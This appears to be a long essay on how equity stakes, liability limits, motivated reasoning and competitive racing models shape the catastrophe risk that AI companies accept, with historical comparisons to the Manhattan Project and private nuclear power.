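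A builder on a fixed salary gains nothing from the launch and might lose a job, so the formula gives them an acceptable risk of zero too. Zero isn't the right answer for society either, because if the launch were worth $5 trillion to the world, the salaried builder and the employee at the cap would both turn down a good bet. But few salaries are entirely fixed. A chief executive who owns no shares but expects a $2 million bonus for launching, and would lose a job worth $10 million in a catastrophe, would accept a 20% risk.

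### Gambling with other people's money

An owner who takes most of the gains while lenders bear most of the losses has a strong incentive to choose projects with a huge payoff and a small chance of success. Jensen and Meckling (1976) used this argument in *Theory of the Firm* to help explain why entrepreneurs don't finance large companies almost entirely by borrowing. They argued that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000. They compared the owner's position to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own.

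Suppose a company owes its lenders $100 million and must choose between two projects. The safe one returns $110 million. The risky one returns either $200 million or nothing, with equal odds, so it returns $100 million on average. The owners keep $10 million from the safe project. They keep $100 million from the risky one half the time, an average of $50 million. They will choose the risky project, although it returns $10 million less on average to owners and lenders combined.

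Jensen and Meckling treat shares in an indebted company as an option to buy the company back from its lenders by paying off the debt. Limited liability lets shareholders walk away if things go badly, and their open-ended claim lets them gain without limit if things go well, so a wider spread of outcomes makes the option more valuable. If the owners in the example could keep no more than $10 million, the risky project would earn them only $5 million on average and they would choose the safe one.

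Lenders who foresee the temptation can protect themselves by charging higher interest and writing restrictions into the loan, so the owners pay for the risk in advance. Jensen and Meckling point out that limited liability only shifts risk from shareholders to creditors, who can demand a premium for accepting it. But most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no contract with the company. In the launch example, the owners risk $1 trillion of their own and $99 trillion that belongs to others, and nobody charges them for risking the $99 trillion.

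### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

If a company expected a court to make it pay afterwards for all the harm it caused, its owners would take that harm into account. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why this fails when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since they can't lose more than they have. Lawyers call a party that can't pay in full "judgment-proof". In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company may build a plant it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

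The severity of the problem depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose a firm with $10 million has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a precaution costing $800,000 would halve that chance. The precaution would save victims $5 million on average. Under strict liability it would save the firm only $500,000, so the firm wouldn't take it. Under a negligence rule that required the precaution, taking it would free the firm from liability and save it $1 million on average, so the firm would take it. Shavell finds the problem less pronounced under negligence, although a firm with few enough assets will still be careless. But a careful firm pays nothing for the risk that remains under this rule, so it may take on too many dangerous projects. Courts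 must also know what proper care is, which is hard to say for a new AI model.

In the launch example, neither rule would change the owners' decision, because the catastrophe destroys the company and they have already lost everything a court could take from it. Abolishing limited liability would not fully solve this, because a 1% owner would owe $1 trillion of the $100 trillion, more than any person has, and would be judgment-proof as well.

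Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined how far the problem applies to AI companies by asking whether they could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 has since raised $81.3 billion, about four times the $20 billion. The problem is worse among smaller providers of AI services. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls AI legal services a classic case, because early-stage companies with limited funds provide many of them.

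But $20 billion is a limit on insurance, and a catastrophe could cost far more. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, roughly 1% of the loss in the launch example. The largest AI companies could probably pay for an accident on the scale of a bad oil spill, but none could pay for the disasters their leaders warn about.

Trout also doubts that inability to pay is the main distortion in these companies' decisions. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This conclusion carries some weight because Trout works for a company that insures AI, and had previously argued for insurance by presenting inability to pay as the industry's main distortion.

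One reason is that the simple theory counts only a company's present assets, whereas its owners also care about future profits. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this concern can make a company either more or less careful. The company may take even more care than society needs if an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, but it will cut back on care if poor profits are more likely to bankrupt it. The company's value in the launch example already includes its expected future profits, so the 50% risk its owners would accept already reflects their fear of losing those profits. Fear of running out of money would raise that figure. If a year's delay carried a 10% chance of the company failing, launching would be worth another $100 billion to the owners, and they would accept a 60% risk. Trout suspects that many AI start-ups see falling behind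 as a more immediate threat than a rare disaster.

Expecting a government rescue would also make the owners bolder. Trout argues that governments increasingly see the industry as critical to the economy and national security, and so may be unable to let it fail. If the owners expected a rescue to save half the company's value, they would have only $500 billion to lose, the same as their gain, and would launch at any level of risk. The public might instead be so angry after an accident that the government cracked down on the whole industry. Owners who expected that would have more reason to be careful.

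### When a catastrophe would kill the owners too

All these calculations treat every dollar as worth the same to its owner, but a second $10 billion changes a person's life much less than the first. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) includes this effect in a model of how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times that. In the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure Jones says is made up.

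The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. On the second assumption, even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify a one-off extinction risk of only about 7%.

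The same reasoning applies to a single rich shareholder. Suppose that a founder's shares are their only wealth and let them spend $4 million a year, a hundred times the average. Launching would raise that to $6 million. A catastrophe that spared the founder would wipe out the shares but leave the gain from launching, and their spending would fall to $2 million. With Jones's value for a year of an average person's life, the highest added risk the founder would accept is:

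| How fast money loses its value | If the founder would survive | If everyone would die |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar adds the same | 50% | 32% |
| Each doubling adds the same | 37% | 3.7% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the one before | 25% | 0.05% |

In the bottom row, the founder would accept about 500 times as much risk of ruin as of death. More money would add almost nothing to a life that is already so comfortable, while death would end that life. Jones likewise concludes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to risk their lives for higher consumption.

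Under the bottom row's assumption, a year of life is worth about $2.8 billion to the founder, so valuing a whole lifetime at $490 billion is less absurd than it sounds. The value of a lifetime also grows faster than the fortune, so a more valuable company would make its founder less willing to risk extinction.

Financial stakes therefore explain why owners might risk a disaster they would survive, such as a cyberattack that ruined other people, much better than they explain why owners might risk extinction. A very rich person who knowingly ran a 10% risk of killing everyone to become richer would probably be making a bad bet even by selfish standards. This conclusion is weaker for someone who wants the money to give it away, as Anthropic's founders say they do with most of theirs. Treating the millionth patient does as much good as treating the first, so extra money loses value much more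 slowly when it goes to charity. But a donor who cares about those patients should also care about the eight billion people who would die in an extinction.

People would accept more risk for a longer life than for more money. In a second version of Jones's model, AI brings a one-off risk of extinction but may also halve the ordinary death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100. If extra money loses value at the faster rate as people get richer, the chance of longer life raises the acceptable risk from about 5% to 29%. However, people wouldn't need shares to live longer, so a scientist on a fixed salary would have as much reason as a founder to take that gamble.

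### What a stake does to belief

The formula gives the risk that a builder will accept, but the decision also depends on what the builder thinks the risk is. A founder who would never accept a 3% chance of extinction might come to believe that the chance was 0.03%, and launch. Money could add to the risk of extinction by biasing that estimate, even among people who would never knowingly trade lives for it.

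Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed a large body of experiments and concluded that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach, but only if they can find reasons that seem good enough to persuade a neutral observer. Someone who wants to believe that they will do well at university may remember more of their past successes than their failures. They feel objective, and don't notice that their memory search was selective or that they could have built a case for the opposite view. They will still accept an unwelcome conclusion if the evidence is strong enough.

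Builders lack strong evidence when they judge the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. A company soon learns how often its model gives wrong answers, because customers complain. It has no such record for extinction, and a clever person can find respectable arguments for a high estimate or a low one. Kunda's account suggests that a preference would have the most influence in this situation. OpenAI's founders admitted in 2017 that the prospect of a financial return had driven their decisions about who would control the company, even though they had far more evidence on that question.

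A builder who gives a high estimate of the danger from AI may still underestimate the risk of launching a particular model. In 2023, as Trout notes, Dario Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, which doesn't sound like wishful thinking. But a launch decision depends on how much risk the model being launched adds. Someone can sincerely believe that AI is very dangerous and also that their own safeguards are good enough, or that a less careful rival would soon release something similar. Those beliefs may be true, but they are also convenient for the builder, and outsiders can't easily check them.

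In several experiments Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their judgements to others thought more carefully and showed less bias. In some, this worked only if people knew they would have to justify their judgements before they saw the evidence, which is a reason to arrange outside review of a model before testing begins. But the participants had no reason to prefer one answer, so the experiments don't show whether the same pressure would work on someone with $10 billion at stake.

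A low estimate of the risk could also come before the stake. Critics in the 1970s argued that people in such experiments might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. Psychologists still debate parts of the theory, and *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) examines three open questions. In the AI industry, people who already thought the risk was manageable may have been the most likely to start a company and keep their shares. Trout cites research showing that technology founders are unusually optimistic and overconfident, and adds that the person willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one who most underestimates the danger. If their optimism came first, replacing their shares with a salary would remove a reason to gamble but would not raise their estimate of the risk.

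## What happens when several owners race for one prize?

A company that delays a launch loses only time if it has no rivals, but with rivals it may also lose the market to whoever launches first. Competition can therefore give the same owner, with the same shares, a much stronger reason to hurry. The recent economic models of this race descend from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), which describes a hypothetical race between several teams to build the first powerful AI.

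Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between zero and *m*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between zero and one. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". A team with an enmity of zero doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of one considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

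Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how skilled anyone is. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *m*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is extra danger in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *m* / (*en*)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than one. With *m* and *e* both equal to one, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls by half, two teams take no risk at all and five run a 60% risk.

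Enmity could come from hatred or ideology, but owning shares in only one team would also produce it. An investor with equal stakes in every team would have no financial reason to care which one won. Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that the race is safest when nobody knows how skilled the teams are. If everyone knows, the leader hurries and takes less care when another team is close behind.

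### Three companies and a commercial prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) numerically models a race between three AI companies. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses one fixed share of its computing power for making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

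Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But going slower also means spending more months with dangerous systems. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, those extra months would be the only effect of going slower, and none of them would have a reason to wait.

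A catastrophe at any of the three companies wipes out all of them. If none happens, half of the industry's value goes to one company as a prize for commercial leadership, and the three split the other half equally. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and a company that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins it 55% of the time.

Now consider what a company gains by finishing a month earlier. At an interest rate of 3% a year, getting its money a month sooner is worth 0.25%. Better odds of the prize are worth another 2.5%, which makes 2.75% in all. The company weighs this against the danger its haste adds, but it counts only a third of that danger, because a catastrophe would ruin three companies and it cares about one. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.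 (Hazard here is the sum of the monthly risks, so a risk of 1% a month for a year makes 12%.)

A common rule that sets one speed for everybody changes both parts of the calculation. Nobody gets ahead by hurrying, so a month saved is worth only the 0.25% in interest, and the rule counts the losses of all three companies. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by 0.25%. Gan's results, with a fourth case in which the companies still compete but each counts all the danger its own research adds, are:

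| | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each company counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

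The common rule is the speed that would be best for the three companies together, ignoring everyone else's losses and what customers would gain from having better AI sooner. Owners with uncapped shares would therefore choose a 6% risk over a 75% risk out of self-interest, if they could bind one another. In the single-company example, owners with no rival would accept a 50% risk, rather than something close to 6%, because finishing a year sooner increased their wealth by half. In Gan's model, finishing a year sooner is worth 3% to a company with no rivals. How careful owners are without competition depends on which of these gains is closer to the truth.

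### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

The risk is 75% in the race and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. The gap arises because the companies compete for the prize and because each neglects the danger it creates for the others. The share attributed to the contest depends on which of these causes is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, a drop equal to 91% of the gap. If each company first starts to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, a drop equal to only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

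The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. The contest raises the value of saving a month elevenfold, from 0.25% to 2.75%, and ignoring two-thirds of the danger then triples the hurdle. Removing either effect makes the other much smaller, so whichever is removed first gets most of the credit, and neither order is more correct.

When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the contest for the prize accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the neglected danger accounts for slightly more of the gap than the contest does.

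All these figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates for real companies. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain a dangerous race, and what would happen without that competition, but it cannot show that competition produces such a race. If arriving first mattered half as much, the companies in the model would take 29 months and run a 49% risk.

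The contest matters less as the assumed danger falls. At a 15% chance of catastrophe, it explains 35% of the gap, even when it is counted first. Below about 12%, it explains nothing, because companies that ignored the danger to others would spend half their computing power on capability even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10%. Gan answers that these estimates cover every way the future might go, while the model concerns a race at full speed, which should be more dangerous. That is reasonable, but the model gives people who put the risk at the surveyed level little reason to blame the prize.

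The 69-month figure also applies to an extreme policy, in which companies spend almost nothing on capability and progress comes mainly from computing power that doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the risk would fall only to 47%.

### When one company holds back

If one of Gan's three companies cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A voluntary agreement would not last, since each company would gain by speeding up again. So in this model, a company is right to say it cannot make the race safe on its own, but it can still remove a good part of the danger.

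Publishing every discovery immediately would work as well as the common rule. No company could get ahead, so they would stop racing. They would also stop neglecting danger. When three companies share all their findings, each one's research supplies a third of both the progress and the danger, so each company weighs the two in their true proportion. Gan points out that in practice publication comes late, companies would keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

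In Gan's model, adding companies makes the race worse: the risk is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found the opposite, that two rivals are the most dangerous number. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how one company's haste affects the total danger. In Gan's main version, each of *n* companies supplies one *n*th of the danger, so a company with more rivals takes less account of its own contribution. In Polborn's model, the least careful company sets the danger for everyone, so a company that considers taking more risk than the rest faces the whole increase. More rivals also make a small advantage less likely to decide the winner. Whether breaking up the largest AI companies would make the race safer therefore depends partly on whether the danger adds up across companies or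 comes mainly from the most reckless one.

In Polborn's model, any player who is more careful than the most reckless one can be a little less careful and improve their odds of winning without adding to the danger. Everyone therefore ends up equally reckless, at a level set by the player who most wants to win. A company whose owners cared little about profit would end up as reckless as the one whose owners cared most. If a slight lead is enough to win, players take extreme risks even for a tiny prize.

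### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", and Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and sets no penalties.

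Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed and leaves each company with as much to gain from finishing early as before. The audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. If every company used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But the companies would race faster, since extra safety work makes speed less dangerous. They would put all their remaining computing power into capability and leave none for serving customers. No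 real company could do that for long. It happens in the model because Gan leaves income from customers out of the companies' calculations. If the companies used the same 25% for safety under a common speed rule, the risk would fall to 4%.

Gan doesn't model the audits. An auditor who could block a release would limit speed as well as improve safety, but the terms Gan describes don't give auditors that power. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they also agreed on how fast to work, they would be competitors agreeing to hold back a product, which Gan acknowledges raises questions of competition law.

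### A disaster that both sides share

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that no disaster, however bad, would frighten everyone out of the race.

Two players can each launch a powerful AI. Launching costs *I*. The AI is safe with probability *p*, and is then worth *V*, of which the player who didn't launch gets a share *f*. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*. The player who launches first can expect

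(1 − *f*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

and the one who follows can expect

*fpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both lines. A player choosing between leading and following subtracts one line from the other, and the disaster disappears. Leading is better whenever

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*f*)*p*)

However large *D* becomes, this threshold stays where it is. A player with no rival would compare launching with doing nothing, and would launch only if

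*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / ((1 − *f*)*p*)

Suppose that launching costs $100 billion, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each player $10 trillion and the winner takes everything. A player with a rival will launch if the AI is worth more than $125 billion, while a player alone would wait until it was worth about $2.6 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". If the AI is worth $1 trillion, for example, a player loses an average of $1.3 trillion by launching it and $2 trillion by letting a rival launch instead. A worse disaster widens the suicide region. If the disaster were ten times as large, the first threshold would stay at $125 billion and the second would rise to about $25 trillion.

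The algebra is correct, but the disaster cancels only if the rival is about to launch an equally dangerous AI whatever the first player does. If neither player launched, both would end up with zero, which is much better than losing $1.3 trillion, so a player who expected the other to wait would wait too. Tan limits the result to a race already under way and accepts that a large enough danger can sustain cooperation before one begins, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in a model for the RAND Corporation.

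The cancellation also fails if entering the race itself adds danger. A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, considers the case where either the winner's or the loser's badly aligned AI could cause the disaster. Then, if the risk is high enough, the only stable outcome is for both sides to pause.

A player who thinks their own AI is safer than the rival's has another reason to launch first. If they think it is five percentage points less likely to cause a $10 trillion disaster, launching first reduces their expected loss by $500 billion. That is more than the cost of launching, so they would go ahead even if they expected to earn nothing. In this case, a larger potential loss makes the player launch sooner. The same reasoning applies to a builder with no shares.

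Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose. The White House accord fits this prediction. Basu describes the accord as a response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, but the companies accepted audits and not a slower pace. However, companies that thought the danger was small would have done the same.

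### Deposits and shared prizes

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a large deposit that only the player who launches can lose. Because it appears in one player's calculation and not in the other's, it doesn't cancel. When the winner takes everything, a deposit of *P* raises the launch threshold to

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*P*) / *p*

A deposit equal to *D* would eliminate the suicide region. A deposit of 2*D* would also make the player wait until launching was worthwhile for both sides combined, since each would lose *D* in the disaster. Tan calls this the double liability rule. In the example it would require a deposit of $20 trillion, which Tan concedes nobody could post against global ruin. Smaller deposits still help. A deposit of $1 trillion would raise the threshold from $125 billion to $375 billion.

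In the formula, the player loses the deposit only if the AI proves unsafe, but Tan wants the player to lose it for launching without an independent safety certificate, whatever happens next. Certain loss is a stronger deterrent, so a smaller deposit would be enough. In the example, $4 trillion would have the same effect as $20 trillion, but even $4 trillion is far too much for any company.

The second remedy is to guarantee the loser part of the prize. The share that closes the suicide region is

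*f* = (1 − *p*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*)

or about 49% in the example. With nearly half the prize guaranteed to both players, neither gains much by going first, and each can afford to think about the disaster again.

Tan likens this to a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The comparison can mislead because the effect depends on who receives the money. If the winner gave half the prize to the public and nothing to the rival, the launch threshold would only double, to $250 billion. Matching the effect of giving 49% to the rival would require giving the public almost 98%. Both kinds of sharing make winning less attractive, but sharing with the rival also makes losing less painful, and in this model the fear of losing causes most of the harm.

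### Racing for something not worth having

A company might also stay in a race even if it expects success to be bad for it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts more into speed, and the winning AI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe. Beyond a critical market size (apparently the number of firms), the expected value of building the AI becomes negative, but the firms race anyway.

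An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Winning is worth $100 billion to a firm, and a catastrophe would cost every firm $300 billion, whether or not it had taken part. Success has a positive expected value if the chance of catastrophe is below 25%. With two firms in the race, the chance is 15% and success is worth $40 billion on average, but with five firms the chance rises to 30% and the average value falls to minus $20 billion.

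Firms keep racing when each believes that its own departure would make little difference to the chance of catastrophe. If one of the five stays, its one-in-five chance of winning is worth $14 billion on average and its expected loss from catastrophe is $90 billion, so it expects to lose $76 billion overall. If it leaves, it gives up any chance of the prize. Should its departure lower the chance of catastrophe only to 28%, it would expect to lose $84 billion, so staying is better. If its departure lowered the chance to 25%, it would expect to lose $75 billion, and leaving would be slightly better.

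Dziuda gave the same explanation to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work: firms face the catastrophe in any case, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why AI company leaders warn about their products while hurrying to build them, even if they aren't lying and money hasn't clouded their judgement. Their calls for regulation might also be sincere, because a firm trapped in such a race would benefit from a rule that slowed everyone down.

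Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the effect of extra resources on risk also changes at the critical size. More money and computing power always make the race end sooner. But when there are few firms, each has something worth protecting and may spend enough of the extra on safety to lower the risk. That makes limits on computing power a doubtful remedy in a small industry. They consider some combination of fewer competitors, credible commitments to go slowly, and a cautious public project more promising. They expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes such a commitment. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and rivals speed up a little if the prize is small compared with what every company keeps.

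### What is the prize, and who receives it?

None of these results requires the prize to be profit. Tan's players are "sovereign agents", and the loser forfeits military and political independence, among other things. The players in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) are the United States and China. Polborn begins with the American and German bomb projects of 1942, whose leaders were competing to win a war and worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Gan describes a commercial prize, but the equations would be the same if the companies were competing for prestige or a place in history. The models therefore support the claim that a valuable prize for the winner makes builders reckless, but they don't show whether profit is the prize that matters most.

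They also treat each company as a single person who wants the company to do well. In reality, founders, directors and staff make the decisions, and their gains differ from the company's. In Gan's model, a founder with 1.4% of the shares would choose the same speed as a salaried manager who faithfully serves the shareholders, because the size of the share cancels out, as it did for a single company. Taking away a decision-maker's shares would change the speed only if it also changed that person's goals.

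Gan's calculation also leaves out personal survival, which would make owners and salaried managers alike accept more delay.

Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of the risk if the people in charge stopped caring about the prize but still wanted their companies to survive. If that happened at all three companies, the contest would disappear and the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If it happened at only one, that company would almost stop its capability research, its rivals would continue somewhat more slowly, and the risk would still be between 57% and 65%.

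## Did the builders of nuclear and biological technology hold such a stake?

The racing models apply to any valuable prize, so they can't show whether builders with no claim on the profits would be more careful. Nuclear and biological technology provide examples of such builders, but also of builders who owned shares, which complicates the argument's account of history.

Recent writers often contrast AI with nuclear technology, as the argument does. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are private, unlike those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. *Against historic normalization*, by the historian Tooze (2026), contrasts "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" with an AI industry that runs on greed, junk bonds and financial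 engineering. Tooze also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Whether the contrast holds depends on who built each technology, how they earned their money, who owned the result and who could have stopped the work.

### The one-dollar contract

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project and hired universities and companies to do most of the work. The physicists earned salaries. DuPont, a chemical company, charged a fee of one dollar to design, build and operate the plant at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium for the bombs.

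DuPont insisted on working without profit or patent rights, according to Smyth in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the Manhattan Project. The government repaid the company's costs, and DuPont had to return any unspent allowance for overheads.

Critics had accused DuPont of profiteering in the First World War. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the company as still sensitive about its image and says it promised to leave the bomb business when the Second World War ended. But the Nuclear Museum quotes Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont manager, as saying that once the company knew the President wanted the plant, "it became a question of patriotic duty". DuPont did return to the business in 1950, with Greenewalt as its president, to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that it again charged a dollar and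 gave up its patents.

The wartime contract also protected DuPont from losses. Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* reproduces a passage in which General Leslie Groves, who led the project, recalled that President Roosevelt initialled a letter explaining that the United States would take responsibility for the unusual hazards. DuPont's shareholders therefore stood to gain nothing if the plant worked and to lose little besides the company's reputation if it blew up, so the company had almost no financial reason to hurry or to be careful.

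The project hurried anyway. When DuPont took the job, the only working reactor had run at 0.2 kilowatts. Making one gram of plutonium a day would take 500 to 1,500 kilowatts, at least 2,500 times as much, and the army wanted far more than that. Smyth wrote that no engineer "in his right mind" would attempt such a jump in peacetime. DuPont built a pilot plant in Tennessee but had to design the Hanford reactors before it could learn much from it.

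The builders also took expensive precautions. Groves moved the main plant from Tennessee to a more isolated site because an accident might have spread radioactive material over nearby towns. DuPont dropped the original plan to cool the reactors with helium, partly because radioactive gas could leak out. Its engineers put the reactors behind thick shields and added controls that could shut them down almost instantly. The people responsible for both the haste and the precautions had no share in any profits.

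Other contractors took ordinary fees. Tennessee Eastman, which ran a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, earned $22,500 a month plus a set amount for each large bank of machines. This gave it some reason to want more machines, but its fee did not depend on how valuable the bomb turned out to be.

### Public ownership and the scientists' patents

After the war, the U.S. Congress made most of these arrangements permanent in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. A new Atomic Energy Commission took ownership of every plant that could make enough material for a bomb. It also owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, including any that private researchers had lawfully made, for which it had to compensate them. The Commission could build weapons only with the President's consent, renewed at least once a year. Its five members earned $15,000 a year ($17,500 for the chairman) and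 could have no other job or business.

Congress also guarded against a kind of insider dealing by barring anyone who had learned through the bomb project where uranium lay on public land from staking a claim to it. But in the Act, Congress justified public ownership on the grounds of national security and the widest possible use of the technology, without saying that profits would make the builders reckless.

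The Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing their material, and compensated owners of existing patents. This mattered because some of the scientists had hoped for a royalty on every reactor, which would have given them an open-ended stake in the nuclear industry.

Enrico Fermi and colleagues in Rome discovered in the 1930s that slowing neutrons down made them much better at producing radioactive materials. They obtained an American patent in 1940, and the process later became essential to reactors. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay*, a history of the patent, describes a dispute between Fermi and the government over royalties for use of the process during and after the war. The Commission eventually paid the seven patent holders $300,000 for revoking part of the patent and infringing it (*Patent Claim Settled*, Physics Today, 1953). An equal split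 would have given each about $43,000, slightly less than three years' pay for a member of the Commission at the 1946 rate.

This payment did not cover the reactor itself, which Fermi had invented with the physicist Leo Szilard. The government secretly filed for a patent on the reactor in December 1944, and the Patent Office issued it in May 1955, six months after Fermi's death, according to Argonne National Laboratory. By then the rights belonged to the government. In 1943, Szilard had given up his claims to earlier inventions for about $15,000, which roughly covered his unpaid research and his lawyer's fees.

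The bomb's inventors cared about money, but they lacked an open-ended stake because the government bought out their claims, at a price it largely controlled, and banned new ones.

The separation between weapons and profit was never complete. Boeing, Lockheed and General Dynamics, companies with ordinary shareholders, built the bombers and missiles that carried the warheads, and they gained when the arsenal grew. Since 2006 private companies have also helped to run Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, for an annual fee that is capped and depends partly on safety. After a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store in 2014 and released radiation, the government cut that year's fee by about 90%, to roughly $6 million.

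### Private reactors

Nuclear power is governed differently. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act so that private companies could own reactors. The National Interest (2025) credits that law with letting America lead safely in both commercial and military nuclear technology. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to the companies. A 1964 amendment ended this monopoly and, according to the notes to the US Code at CustomsMobile, added the words "whether owned by the Government or others".

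From then on, a power company's shareholders could own the reactor, the fuel and the profits, but in practice their stake was weaker than an AI investor's. Most American power companies had local monopolies, and state officials set their prices to cover costs plus a reasonable return. If a reactor ran unusually well, much of the benefit went to customers through lower bills. In the late 1990s, some states began to let reactor owners sell electricity at market prices, which made their incentives more like those of other companies.

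Reactor owners also needed one licence to build a plant and another to run it, and the regulator could close it later. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for two years after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The first regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, had been less independent. It promoted nuclear power and made material for bombs while regulating reactors, until Congress split its regulatory and research work between two new bodies in 1974, as EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* recounts.

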